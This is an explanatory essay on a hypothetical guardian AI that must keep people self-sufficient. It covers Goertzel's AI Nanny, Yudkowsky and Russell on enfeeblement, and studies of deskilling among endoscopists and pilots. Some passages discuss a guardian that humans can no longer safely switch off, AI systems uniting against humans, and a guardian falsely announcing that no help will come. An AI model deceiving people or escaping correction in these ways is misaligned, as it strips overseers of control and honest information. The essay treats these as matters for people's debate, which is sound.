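# Requiring a guardian AI to keep people self-sufficient

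## What is a guardian AI, and what would a self-sufficiency mandate require?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than people, that has the lasting task of protecting humanity from catastrophe. Its proponents mostly have in mind catastrophes that people would cause, such as engineered diseases, new weapons and rival AI systems that nobody can control. An AI able to prevent these could presumably also grow food, treat the sick and keep the water running, and most people would have little reason to refuse this help. A self-sufficiency mandate is a binding requirement that the guardian still keep people able to manage without it.

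No guardian AI exists. Developers have built powerful AI systems, but nobody has given one the lasting task of protecting humanity, or the worldwide authority the task would need. Still, the hope behind the idea is common enough. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind conflicting opinions on AI risk, contains six chains of argument, from five speakers, in which superintelligent AI solves the threats to humanity's existence.

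### The AI Nanny

A well-known version of the guardian is the "AI Nanny" of Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across many domains. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes an AGI that would keep the planet under control for a while. The aim was to allow more time before the Singularity, the hypothesised point at which smart machines design still smarter ones and people can no longer understand events.

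His argument has five premises. First, nobody can feasibly halt technological progress. Second, as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Third, people will become less able to spot such dangers and stop them. Fourth, an AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a machine with a high chance of launching a good Singularity. Fifth, it would be undesirable to hold technology back permanently or for a very long time. He presents the first four as factual claims that are likely but uncertain, and the fifth as a value judgement. The fifth is why his guardian is temporary.

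The nanny's intelligence would be only somewhat above the human level, where "somewhat" is measured against the distance between humans and apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, command a huge number of robots, and be connected to factories, vehicles and buildings. It would have seven built-in goals. Two are strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence. Two are mandates to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water, housing and similar goods, and to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. Two more make it partly answerable to people. It should avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it should stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its goals. Finally, it must cede control of the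 world within 200 years.

Goertzel's AI nanny would cede control to a more intelligent AI, not to people. He compares it to a nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. But children with an ordinary nanny also learn to cook and cross the road, while his sketch gives the machine teacher robots and no goal of teaching anybody anything. The growing up he has in mind is mostly research into how to bring about a good Singularity, and if 200 years prove too few, he suggests launching the nanny again for a couple of hundred more. At 25 years per generation, eight or sixteen generations would live under a system that has orders to abolish scarcity but none to keep anyone able to produce food or clean water.

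According to a summary on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that building a safe nanny, even a limited one, would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that stand in the way of "Friendly AI". That term means a superintelligence that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Goertzel finds it implausible that a nanny could be harder to build than a machine that rewrites itself and stays friendly throughout. Both sides may be right. Freezing the nanny's intelligence removes the problem of keeping its goals intact through rounds of self-improvement, but not the problem of stating those goals so that a machine with control of the world can't misinterpret them. Goertzel concedes that this second problem has no perfect solution. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after launch,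 when nobody could undo it.

A self-sufficiency mandate would give a guardian AI one more goal, and people don't yet know how to state such a machine's goals precisely. But it would also be the most important goal if some of the others were stated wrongly.

Other versions differ in how the arrangement ends and what kind of mind does the guarding. Goertzel's follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently, and the LessWrong summary adds one that steps aside once certain conditions hold. *First human upload as AI Nanny* would give the job to an upload, a digital copy of a human mind, on the grounds that it would differ less from people and so carry less risk. Another variant uses narrow AI, rather than general intelligence, for worldwide policing. If the guardian will leave on a known date,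 people are certain to need their training in self-sufficiency, but if it is meant to stay for good, they may never need it, and every generation will feel some temptation to stop training.

### One protector, one point of failure

In engineering, a single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops the whole system. A guardian AI would become one gradually, as the farmers, nurses and waterworks crews who still know their jobs retire and nobody replaces them. People would then be unable to live without it, so they couldn't safely turn it off, whatever it was doing. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes how AGIs make more of the decisions as people come to rely on them, and become harder to replace over time even if they stop being subservient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also lists human dependence among the reasons why a simple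 off switch may not be enough.

The service could stop in at least four ways. The guardian could malfunction, either through a software fault or because it misinterprets its goals in some unusual situation. It could be damaged, for example by a war or a solar storm that disables its data centres and power lines. Somebody could take control of it and make its help conditional on obedience. Goertzel grants that the builders might hide an override in it for themselves, but thinks an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely. Finally, the guardian could retire on schedule, as the AI Nanny would, and its successor might not continue the service.

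Spare guardians would help if one were damaged, but they would help much less with a malfunction, because copies share the original's flaws. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents an evolutionary model of this problem. AI systems of one lineage may have the same weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour), training infrastructure and computing resources, so a single shock can hit all of them at once. Their recovery depends partly on humans restoring them, which a shrinking human population is less able to do. The model is a stylised one of two populations and includes no measurements of human skill, but it raises the possibility that a temporary failure would become a lasting one if the people who would restart the guardian had forgotten how.

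Separately built guardians that watch one another would do better than copies of a single guardian. Sotala and Yampolskiy think a society of AGIs might catch one member going wrong. They add that this wouldn't help if most members had flawed programming, and that the greatest challenge is to make sure the AGIs don't unite against humans. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, now puts his hopes in open, decentralised AGI on networks of machines with no central owner or controller. That would make capture harder, but it wouldn't by itself keep people able to do practical work such as running a pump.

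One advantage of human skill is that it fails for different reasons than software does. But people who can run a waterworks still can't do the guardian's main job, which we assume was beyond them from the start. The mandate could therefore keep people fed and supplied after the guardian stopped, but it couldn't protect them from whatever the guardian had been holding off.

### The three duties

The mandate requires the guardian to teach people skills, to leave them some real work even though it would do that work better, and to limit its help where that help would make them dependent.

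To supply a town with water, someone has to draw it from the river, settle and filter out the dirt, add enough chlorine to kill germs, keep up the pressure in the mains and mend them when they burst. A guardian without a self-sufficiency mandate would do all of this very well, and the residents would only have to turn on their taps.

Under the duty to train, the guardian teaches a crew of residents to test samples, calculate chlorine doses, start pumps by hand, and identify the valves that isolate a broken main. Much of this training can take place on a simulator with invented faults. Under the duty to reserve tasks, the crew then runs the real plant for, say, one week in four. The town accepts that the crew doses less exactly and makes repairs more slowly than the guardian. The duty to hold back help applies when the chlorine level starts to fall and the crew doesn't know why. The guardian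 could name the faulty valve at once, but it waits or asks what they have checked, and takes over only if the water is about to become unsafe.

The three duties depend on one another. The crew needs training because untrained people running the plant would endanger the town, and it needs real work because a course alone doesn't give it experience running the plant. If the guardian answers every question as soon as it comes up, the crew will spend the reserved week merely following its instructions. All three duties bind the guardian, not the residents, and they leave open whether anyone has to join the crew.

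### Skill with and without the machine

The mandate is meant to preserve unassisted skill, which is what a person can do without the AI. People can perform well with the AI even if they couldn't do the work without it. A crew that has worked for ten years with the guardian's prompts may have a perfect record, but no one could tell from that record how well the crew would work without the guardian.

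Suppose an operator ran the plant by hand for twenty years before the guardian took over. She may lose the skill through lack of use, which is called deskilling. Her apprentice, who arrived after the guardian took over, never acquired the skill because AI did the work during his training, which is called never-skilling. Never-skilling is probably worse for a town in trouble, because the operator may relearn fairly quickly, while the apprentice starts from nothing and has nobody to teach him once she has died. Under a guardian that lasts two centuries, deskilling is a problem for the first generation or so, and people born later who lack the skill will never have had it.

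Enfeeblement is the wider condition in which people gradually lose knowledge, skill and initiative by relying on machines. The definition includes initiative because a town could have all the manuals for its water supply, and people able to follow them, but no one who still thinks of the supply as something the town could run.

A skill reserve is the group of people who stay able to do a task without the guardian in case it fails. For running the water supply of a town of 20,000, it might number a few dozen. Self-sufficiency in this sense is a property of communities, so any one resident can remain unable to work a pump, as most people are now, as long as someone within reach can.

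### Where the mandate comes from

No founding text appears to set out the whole mandate, and its parts come from several largely unrelated literatures. The idea of a guardian AI comes from Goertzel and his critics. The reasons for limiting its help come from writers such as Stuart Russell, who warns of enfeeblement, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has asked how much help is good for people. The evidence on skill comes from research on automation, education and professional training.

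*It's Not the AI* (2025) partly anticipates the mandate in the first of its ten commandments, "Foster & Protect Human Capabilities", which advises people to use AI for learning and reflection and not to hand over their thinking to it. The mandate puts the obligation on the AI instead of the user, which makes sense if the temptation to delegate is strong and each act of delegating is harmless by itself, as when a resident of the town lets the guardian fix a leak.

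### Three conflicts

The mandate's most obvious drawback is inefficiency. For one week in four, the town gets worse water management than it could have, and the crew spend their time on work a machine would do better. If the mandate also covers farming, medicine and electricity, the loss could be large. If the guardian never fails, the town gains nothing in return except whatever the crew enjoyed or learned.

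People may also want the freedom to delegate. If nobody volunteered for the crew, the town would have to make practice mandatory by setting a fixed share of tasks that people must do without AI. Somebody would then have to justify this to residents who would rather do something else. Appealing to their extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, may not satisfy those who have to work the night shift. The AI Nanny might also be unable to insist, because its own goals would weigh heavily against imposing the practice if a strong majority opposed it.

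The mandate conflicts more deeply with the guardian's task of protection. A guardian that waits while the crew hunts for a fault lets a danger grow when it could end it. Some of the skills the crew learns are also dual-use, meaning they can help people survive or cause mass harm. Someone who knows how to disinfect a water supply, for example, has a fair idea of how to poison one. Goertzel wanted an AI nanny because small groups were gaining the means to do enormous damage. A mandate to spread technical competence, and to stand back while people use it, works against that purpose.

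## Why would full provision be bad for people?

The duty to keep people self-sufficient takes effort and spreads dangerous knowledge, so it needs a good reason. Writers who warn against depending on a machine's help tend to give two reasons without separating them. The insurance argument is that people need skills in case the guardian fails. The intrinsic argument is that steering one's own life has value in itself, so people would lose something under full provision even if the guardian never failed. Each argument alone would lead to a quite different mandate.

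### Insurance and steering

On the insurance argument, a reserve of skills is worth roughly the chance that the guardian stops, multiplied by the harm that skilled people could then prevent. If engineers made the guardian ten times less likely to fail, the reserve would be worth about a tenth as much. The argument applies only to skills that keep people alive or let them rebuild, such as supplying water, growing food and treating infections. It doesn't matter who has these skills or whether they enjoy the work. In the town of 20,000, thirty well-trained people could keep the water running without any help from their neighbours.

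*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts handing decisions to AI as an existential catastrophe only if people lose their influence over civilisation's course with no realistic way to regain it. People who hand over decisions may still have real decision rights, alternatives to switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The paper also allows that a recovering civilisation need not reproduce today's technologies, so a skill reserve could be much smaller than the modern economy. But it does not estimate the chance of failure, so a town could not use it to decide how large a reserve to keep as insurance.

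The intrinsic argument gets stronger, if anything, as the guardian becomes more reliable, because less then depends on people. It also applies to everyone. Thirty operators can supply 20,000 people with water, but their work doesn't give the other 19,970 anything that depends on them. Almost any skill will do, though, including building boats, running a school or bringing up a child, provided that the result really depends on the person doing it. The skill doesn't have to be useful in an emergency.

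A town could therefore satisfy one argument and completely fail the other. It might have a highly skilled waterworks crew while thousands of other residents have nothing to do. A town where people are absorbed in building boats and writing poetry might still run out of clean water within days if the guardian failed.

### Help that leaves nothing to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, worked out a version of the intrinsic argument for a world with superintelligence in *Free to Optimize* (2009). The essay begins with the standard rationale for courts following precedent, which is that a legal system must above all be predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans knowing the legal consequences. Judges provide a stable setting in which other people can improve their own lives, and need not make the world perfect themselves.

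He uses "optimization" to mean steering the future towards outcomes one prefers. Someone who lives by her own strength does some of this steering herself and partly understands how her actions lead to results. A helper also steers her future, in roughly the direction she would choose. Human helpers still leave plenty for her to do, because they can't foresee much and aren't far cleverer than she is, but a superintelligence might leave her nothing to do.

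Yudkowsky sees two dangers in full provision. The help can be so strong that it cuts the link between a person's choices and the outcome she wants. People can also believe the help is so reliable that they no longer feel pressure to use their own strength. He compares the second danger to what happens to some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds, who still have things to do but little reason to do them. He adds that not every such child withers, and that genes matter as well as upbringing.

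Since the loss of effort depends on what people believe, the guardian could try to prevent it by falsely announcing that no help would come. Somebody who cared only about insurance might accept this lie, because it would keep people practising. Yudkowsky rejects it because a person who wants to steer her own life wants more than the belief that she does, and he thinks a friendly AI should respect that. He is also wary of altering people's minds so that they keep trying despite the safety net, and would rather change their surroundings first.

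### The $250 gift and the $1,000,000 gift

To explain the cut link, Yudkowsky imagines a very powerful AI that predicts a person will earn $999,750 by her own efforts. The AI ensures she has at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250. Counted in dollars, she made 99.975% of the money herself. But if she had done nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the whole $1,000,000, so her work made no difference to the total.

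Now suppose the AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 and leaves her to earn what she can. She works as before and ends up with $1,999,750. The gift is 4,000 times as large, yet Yudkowsky thinks it interferes less with her life, because each dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total. The middle row below is an extra case to make the pattern clearer.

| She earns | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
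|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If *e* is her earnings, she ends up with max(*e*, 1,000,000) under the top-up and *e* + 1,000,000 under the flat gift. Under the top-up, her total is the same whatever she earns, up to a million dollars.

Yudkowsky includes the obvious reply that the AI hands over $250 and leaves, so if she then stopped working, she would have only $250. His answer draws on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a very accurate predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second box with a sure $1,000. People who take just the closed box reason that the predictor has probably foreseen their choice and put the money there. Similarly, if she were to decide not to work, the AI would have foreseen it and given her the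 million.

The worry remains even if one rejects this reasoning about Newcomb's problem, as many philosophers do. A guardian that stayed and made up each year's shortfall would make extra earnings just as pointless, without needing to predict anything. It would work like a welfare payment that falls by a dollar for every dollar the recipient earns.

Now suppose the AI gave the flat million because it wanted her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The gift and the total are the same as before, but the AI has again picked the outcome in advance. Yudkowsky accepts that this is worse, which means the value of her life depends partly on how the AI reached its decision. He admits that this is strange but defends it. He doesn't care who cures cancer or how, but he thinks that when people want to live a life, part of what they want is a particular way of getting there.

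Two commenters on the essay suggested a simpler test: look at what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less, and ask whether the outcome would have changed in proportion. This seems better for anyone writing a mandate, because inspectors would need to know the guardian's policy on helping but wouldn't have to read its thoughts.

The arrangement at the waterworks looks doubtful by that test. The guardian steps in before the water becomes unsafe, so the town gets safe water however well or badly the crew works, which makes the guardian's help a top-up. This doesn't weaken the insurance argument, because the crew still gets its practice. To satisfy the intrinsic argument, something else has to depend on the crew, such as how long the pressure stays low or how much the repair costs the town.

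### Objections to the example

A late comment under *Free to Optimize* defends measuring the AI's help in dollars, by comparing her earnings with what she would have earned without the AI. The difference is $250. This measures the size of the gift well, but it doesn't show whether she could have changed the total, which is what worried Yudkowsky.

Another commenter pointed out that her future did depend on her choice. If she works, the AI gives her little and she earns a fortune herself. If she doesn't, the AI gives her a fortune and she lives in idleness. Her bank balance is the same either way, but the two lives are very different, so the example shows only that the balance no longer depends on her. The objection would no longer apply if the guardian also made up for any shortfall in her health, friendships and reputation, and full provision is closer to that than to a single payment.

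The philosopher Toby Ord questioned what exactly she had lost, asking whether two people with identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said they could, because by fun he meant a good life rather than a pleasant experience. In his view, a man in love with a real woman is better off than a man in love with a convincing but mindless puppet, even if neither could tell the difference. Ord replied that this was a non-hedonistic theory of the good life, and that "Fun Theory", the name of the series the essay belongs to, was misleading.

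The intrinsic argument depends on which side of this disagreement is right. Someone who thinks only experiences matter has no reason to object to full provision as long as people feel good under it, but could still accept the insurance argument.

### Rules in place of a helper

Yudkowsky's remedy is to improve the world's rules and then stop meddling. People would pray to anything that resembled a god. Nobody prays for gravity to make an exception for an aeroplane, because people know that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so they learn how it works and build accordingly. The kindest help might therefore be better rules, stable and understandable enough for people to use in shaping their own futures. He offers this as a minimum that any other solution should match.

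A guardian on this model might announce that it will stop epidemics and large fires and leave everything else to the residents. One commenter compared this to unemployment benefit, preferring a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks to an official who decides how much help would be good for each claimant.

Another feared that the rules would be too complicated. "Nobody starves" is simple to say, but guaranteeing it would require some intelligence to apply the rule, and people might end up living under an alien mind that they understood less well than a humanlike god. Someone replied that only the rules have to be comprehensible, not the process that produces them, and that a machine that understands people could make this one of its aims. That may be so, but human lawmakers have not managed it. Yudkowsky rates modern legal systems poorly because no single person can know all the regulations.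 One proposal in a follow-up comment is that a person should be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. A self-sufficiency mandate could reasonably face the same test.

A third commenter would lose all motivation on learning that somebody had made the rules easier than independent life. The same person also wanted an easier place to rest when the challenge became too painful, and "fundamental choices" instead of choices within a scheme the AI had devised. Yudkowsky's remedy of stable rules restores the link between choice and outcome, but people will know if the rules have been made easy, and some will still stop trying.

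### Russell's shoelaces

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the loss of effort could spread through a whole culture. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, which they did because they had to. He suspects that the culture of rewarding skill, with school grades and Nobel prizes for example, exists mostly because skill has been useful. Once skill is no longer useful, that culture may decay very rapidly. He ranks the result as a disaster alongside nuclear war and climate change, and compares it to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except listen to lectures.

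Russell doesn't expect natural curiosity to keep people learning if everything is provided for them. He says children who grow up among wolves may learn to survive but don't write poetry or try to learn physics. This is weak evidence, because such children lacked language and human company, not just the need to earn a living. People have also kept learning chess since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, although they have no practical need to, which counts against his view. But chess doesn't teach practical skills such as running a waterworks. Chess players have also always been a minority, and no one knows whether most people would learn anything so demanding if they never had to.

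Russell's remedy is a machine whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, which it would have to learn. People don't want to be enfeebled in the long run, so the machine would sometimes refuse to help. It would tell a person to tie his own shoelaces, as parents do when they decide a child should work it out himself. The machine's duty to hold back help would follow from its purpose, so it wouldn't need a separate rule.

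Parents step back for both of the reasons in this section. They won't always be there, and they want the child to become a person who manages his own affairs. If the helper never leaves, the first reason no longer applies, so it matters which one the machine is acting on. A parent who only wanted the child to cope alone could buy him velcro shoes instead of teaching him to tie laces. The comparison with parents also assumes that the child will catch up with the parent. Adults would never catch up with a guardian AI, so it would keep refusing to do things for them all their lives.

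In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) doubts that the machines' restraint would last. He writes that they may offer to stand back so that people have to exert themselves, but exertion is tiring, and people might then design machines that are a little more helpful than the machines would otherwise wish to be. He calls this slope "very slippery indeed". This is a good reason to make the mandate binding, since the people it protects would also be tempted to relax it.

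### Enfeeblement as a loss of care

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) describes enfeeblement as a loss of the know-how people need to maintain their civilisation, until they are like passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks this misses the greater loss. People could also lose the ability to care about anything, by which Rousse means being involved in the world in a way that makes some things matter more than others. Caring in this sense isn't necessarily good, since the members of a drug cartel also care about their business.

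Rousse treats care as four skills that people can cultivate and that fade without use. The first is being open to things that seem important before knowing what use they are. The second is putting vague concerns into words, as women did with the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped them organise against it. The third is committing to a project or a person without any guarantee that it will turn out well. The fourth is coordinating with others by making requests and promises and holding one another to them. An AI that smooths over every difficulty, drafts every message, recommends the best option and arranges everybody's schedule would take away people's chances to practise all four.

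The guardian could train an excellent waterworks crew and still decide who works which shift, write the crew's complaints to the council and choose when to replace the mains. The crew would be skilled but, on Rousse's account, enfeebled. To prevent that, the duty to reserve tasks would have to cover some of the deciding, arguing and promising as well as running the pumps.

Rousse's argument is philosophical and includes no evidence that people who lose these occasions also lose the capacity. Someone whose AI takes over her scheduling may simply have more time for her children. Still, the argument offers an explanation of how people could lose initiative as well as know-how.

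### Don't people already depend on others?

Most people today can't grow their own food, set a broken leg or repair a power line. They depend on specialists, who depend on machines, and few people seem to feel that their lives are worse for it. If relying on specialists does no harm, it's not obvious why relying on a guardian AI would.

One difference is that when people rely on each other, somebody can still do each of these jobs. A person who relies on a farmer may not know how to farm, but humanity still does. Dependence among people is also mutual. The farmer who feeds the doctor will need the doctor one day, so each has a reason to treat the other decently. The guardian would not have that reason, because it would need nothing from the town.

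Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, adds a reply that holds even if the guardian never fails. Yao imagines an AI that carries out every task flawlessly but has no authority to decide what the tasks are for. People can rely on it, as voters rely on representatives, provided they can still criticise and replace it. To do so, they must be able to set goals, give and demand reasons, challenge decisions, refuse an arrangement and rebuild it, and take part in the practices where people learn these things. Nobody needs to understand everything, but having a few experts isn't enough, because everyone else may have no way to get an explanation or a remedy.

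This argument differs somewhat from both the insurance argument and the intrinsic one. The skills are useful for judging the guardian rather than replacing it, and many more than thirty people in the town would need them. The argument is even stronger for a guardian AI, which would have to make choices that no amount of accuracy can settle, such as how much freedom to give up for a little more safety.

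Another objection is that people can lose some skills with little harm. Many adults have forgotten how to do long division, for example, and calculators do it for them. Yao agrees that some skills become obsolete, such as grinding grain, steering by the stars and calculating with logarithm tables. Whether the loss matters depends on whether practising the skill also taught judgement. A doctor needn't work out every risk score by hand, but has to notice when a figure is implausible. Similarly, a water operator can safely use a calculator to work out that a tank of four million litres needs 8 kilograms of chlorine at two milligrams per litre, as long as she would still notice that an answer of 80 was wrong.

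Past losses of skill also did little harm because they came one at a time, among people who kept most of their other skills. A guardian could take over everything within a generation. Yao observes that each successful delegation can remove another chance to learn how to keep delegation under control. How much skill people lose this way is an empirical question.

People may also want to preserve a skill only out of nostalgia, since they easily mistake familiar work for essential work. Yao takes this concern seriously because many old routines were inefficient or excluded people. A rule that everyone must do every step unaided would also be hardest on disabled people and those with the least time. Difficulty has no value in itself, so Yao would keep a practice only if it gives people a real opportunity to use a capacity that matters, and would let AI take over the rest.

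Somebody still has to decide which capacities matter, and the intrinsic argument gives little guidance. It may show that people should have something real to do, but not that it should be weaving or handwriting, so anyone who cites it to defend a particular craft is probably being nostalgic. The insurance argument has a plainer test, which is whether people would need the skill to survive and recover if they lost the guardian. Wherever tractors would outlast the guardian, people would need to know how to repair them but not how to plough with oxen.

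## Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The clearest evidence on whether people lose skills they already have comes from experts who learned their job before they had AI. The most closely studied are endoscopists who perform colonoscopies. They pass a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and slowly draw it back, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the same video and mark anything that looks like a polyp, while the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove. Researchers can measure unassisted skill by counting how often the doctor finds adenomas on days when the AI is off.

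### The Polish colonoscopy study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how often endoscopists at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

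The centres installed the AI in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers later used the records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre after installation so that doctors had time to get used to the system. The "after" figure therefore describes AI-free days in a period when the same doctors were using AI on other days. The before-and-after comparison is observational, because random allocation decided only which days had AI after installation.

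Later papers often misdescribe the study. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, wrongly imply that the before-and-after comparison was randomized, and write that AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite the study as evidence of "regression through disuse", although the doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) says that detection fell after the AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced endoscopists, but the study included no inexperienced endoscopists.

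### What else could explain the fall?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gathers the published criticisms of the study: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study reported no withdrawal times, it covered only 19 doctors, and its secondary outcomes did not fall significantly.

The differences in patients' age and sex probably matter less than they seem to. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma were 30% lower after the AI was introduced, and 31% lower after adjusting for sex and whether the patient was over 60. But the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the two groups could still have differed in ways nobody recorded.

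The secondary outcomes are also weaker evidence against deskilling than "no significant fall" suggests. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is about the same proportion as the fall in the main measure. The numbers varied so much between patients that chance could account for this drop. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

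The missing withdrawal times are a more serious problem. Withdrawal time is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back, and a doctor who hurries will miss more. The doctors had a reason to hurry because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload, rather than the AI, might explain the fall.

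The results on AI days don't show whether the AI caused the drop in detection. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found on their own before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI was making up part of a loss it had caused. But if busier doctors were rushing, or the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would also have dropped both with and without the AI, with the AI recovering some of the difference. To distinguish between these explanations, the study would have needed similar doctors who faced the same surge in patients but never used AI.

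The fall was also steepest at the centres that had started highest, one of which dropped 12 points from 39.7%. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials, which seems right.

### Forgetting or looking less hard?

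Even if the fall was real and the AI caused it, "forgetting" would be an odd description. Each doctor had done an average of about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies in the period studied, after a career of thousands without AI, and that is too few to make someone forget what an adenoma looks like.

A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They point to an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while an AI was helping them look for polyps. The doctors may have started waiting for the AI to draw a box around a possible polyp, and kept some of that habit when the AI was off.

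Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, use a gentler term for this, "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does one part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to others, such as exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. That may be a fair description, though no outcome in the Polish study clearly improved. They argue that reallocation does harm only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. A self-sufficiency mandate is meant for the case where the AI is absent.

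Which explanation is right affects how easily people could recover. If the guardian failed, a waterworks crew that had only grown inattentive could recover within days, once they noticed that it was no longer monitoring the chlorine, but a crew that had forgotten how to find a fault would need retraining.

### Two studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

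| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. Three of the experienced doctors improved and three declined. This was a planned trial that compared each doctor's results before and after, so it avoids some of the Polish study's weaknesses. But it had no group that never used AI, and it couldn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from odds 24% lower than before to odds 12% higher. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

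The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. The paper's remarks on aversion to algorithms half suggest that they mostly ignored the AI's boxes. If so, they never came to depend on them, and the trial provides little evidence about experts who do.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, while theirs measured doctors who no longer had it at all. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade after the AI is removed, which would reconcile the two results. Temporary deskilling would still be a problem for a town, which would need its crew to be competent in the week the guardian failed. The Norwegian figure for the last phase averages about 174 colonoscopies per experienced doctor, so a bad first week would hardly show in it.

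A longer study points the same way as the Norwegian one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years at a single centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed got better, and the weaker ones stayed about the same.

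Three years is a far more useful period than three months, but doctors also tend to improve over three years, and ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss of skill. The editorial on the study calls the result reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI system. A letter on the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, with more than twice the rate of cancer. It suggests that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. This worry is about working with AI rather than losing the ability to work without it, but it does mean that a steady adenoma detection rate doesn't guarantee that doctors are still good at finding dangerous growths.

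### What pilots kept and what they lost

Pilots have used automation for much longer than endoscopists have. The studies of pilots' skills cover autopilots and flight computers that follow fixed rules, not modern AI, but Margondai and colleagues still regard aviation as the best-established template for how automation affects skill.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation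 was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

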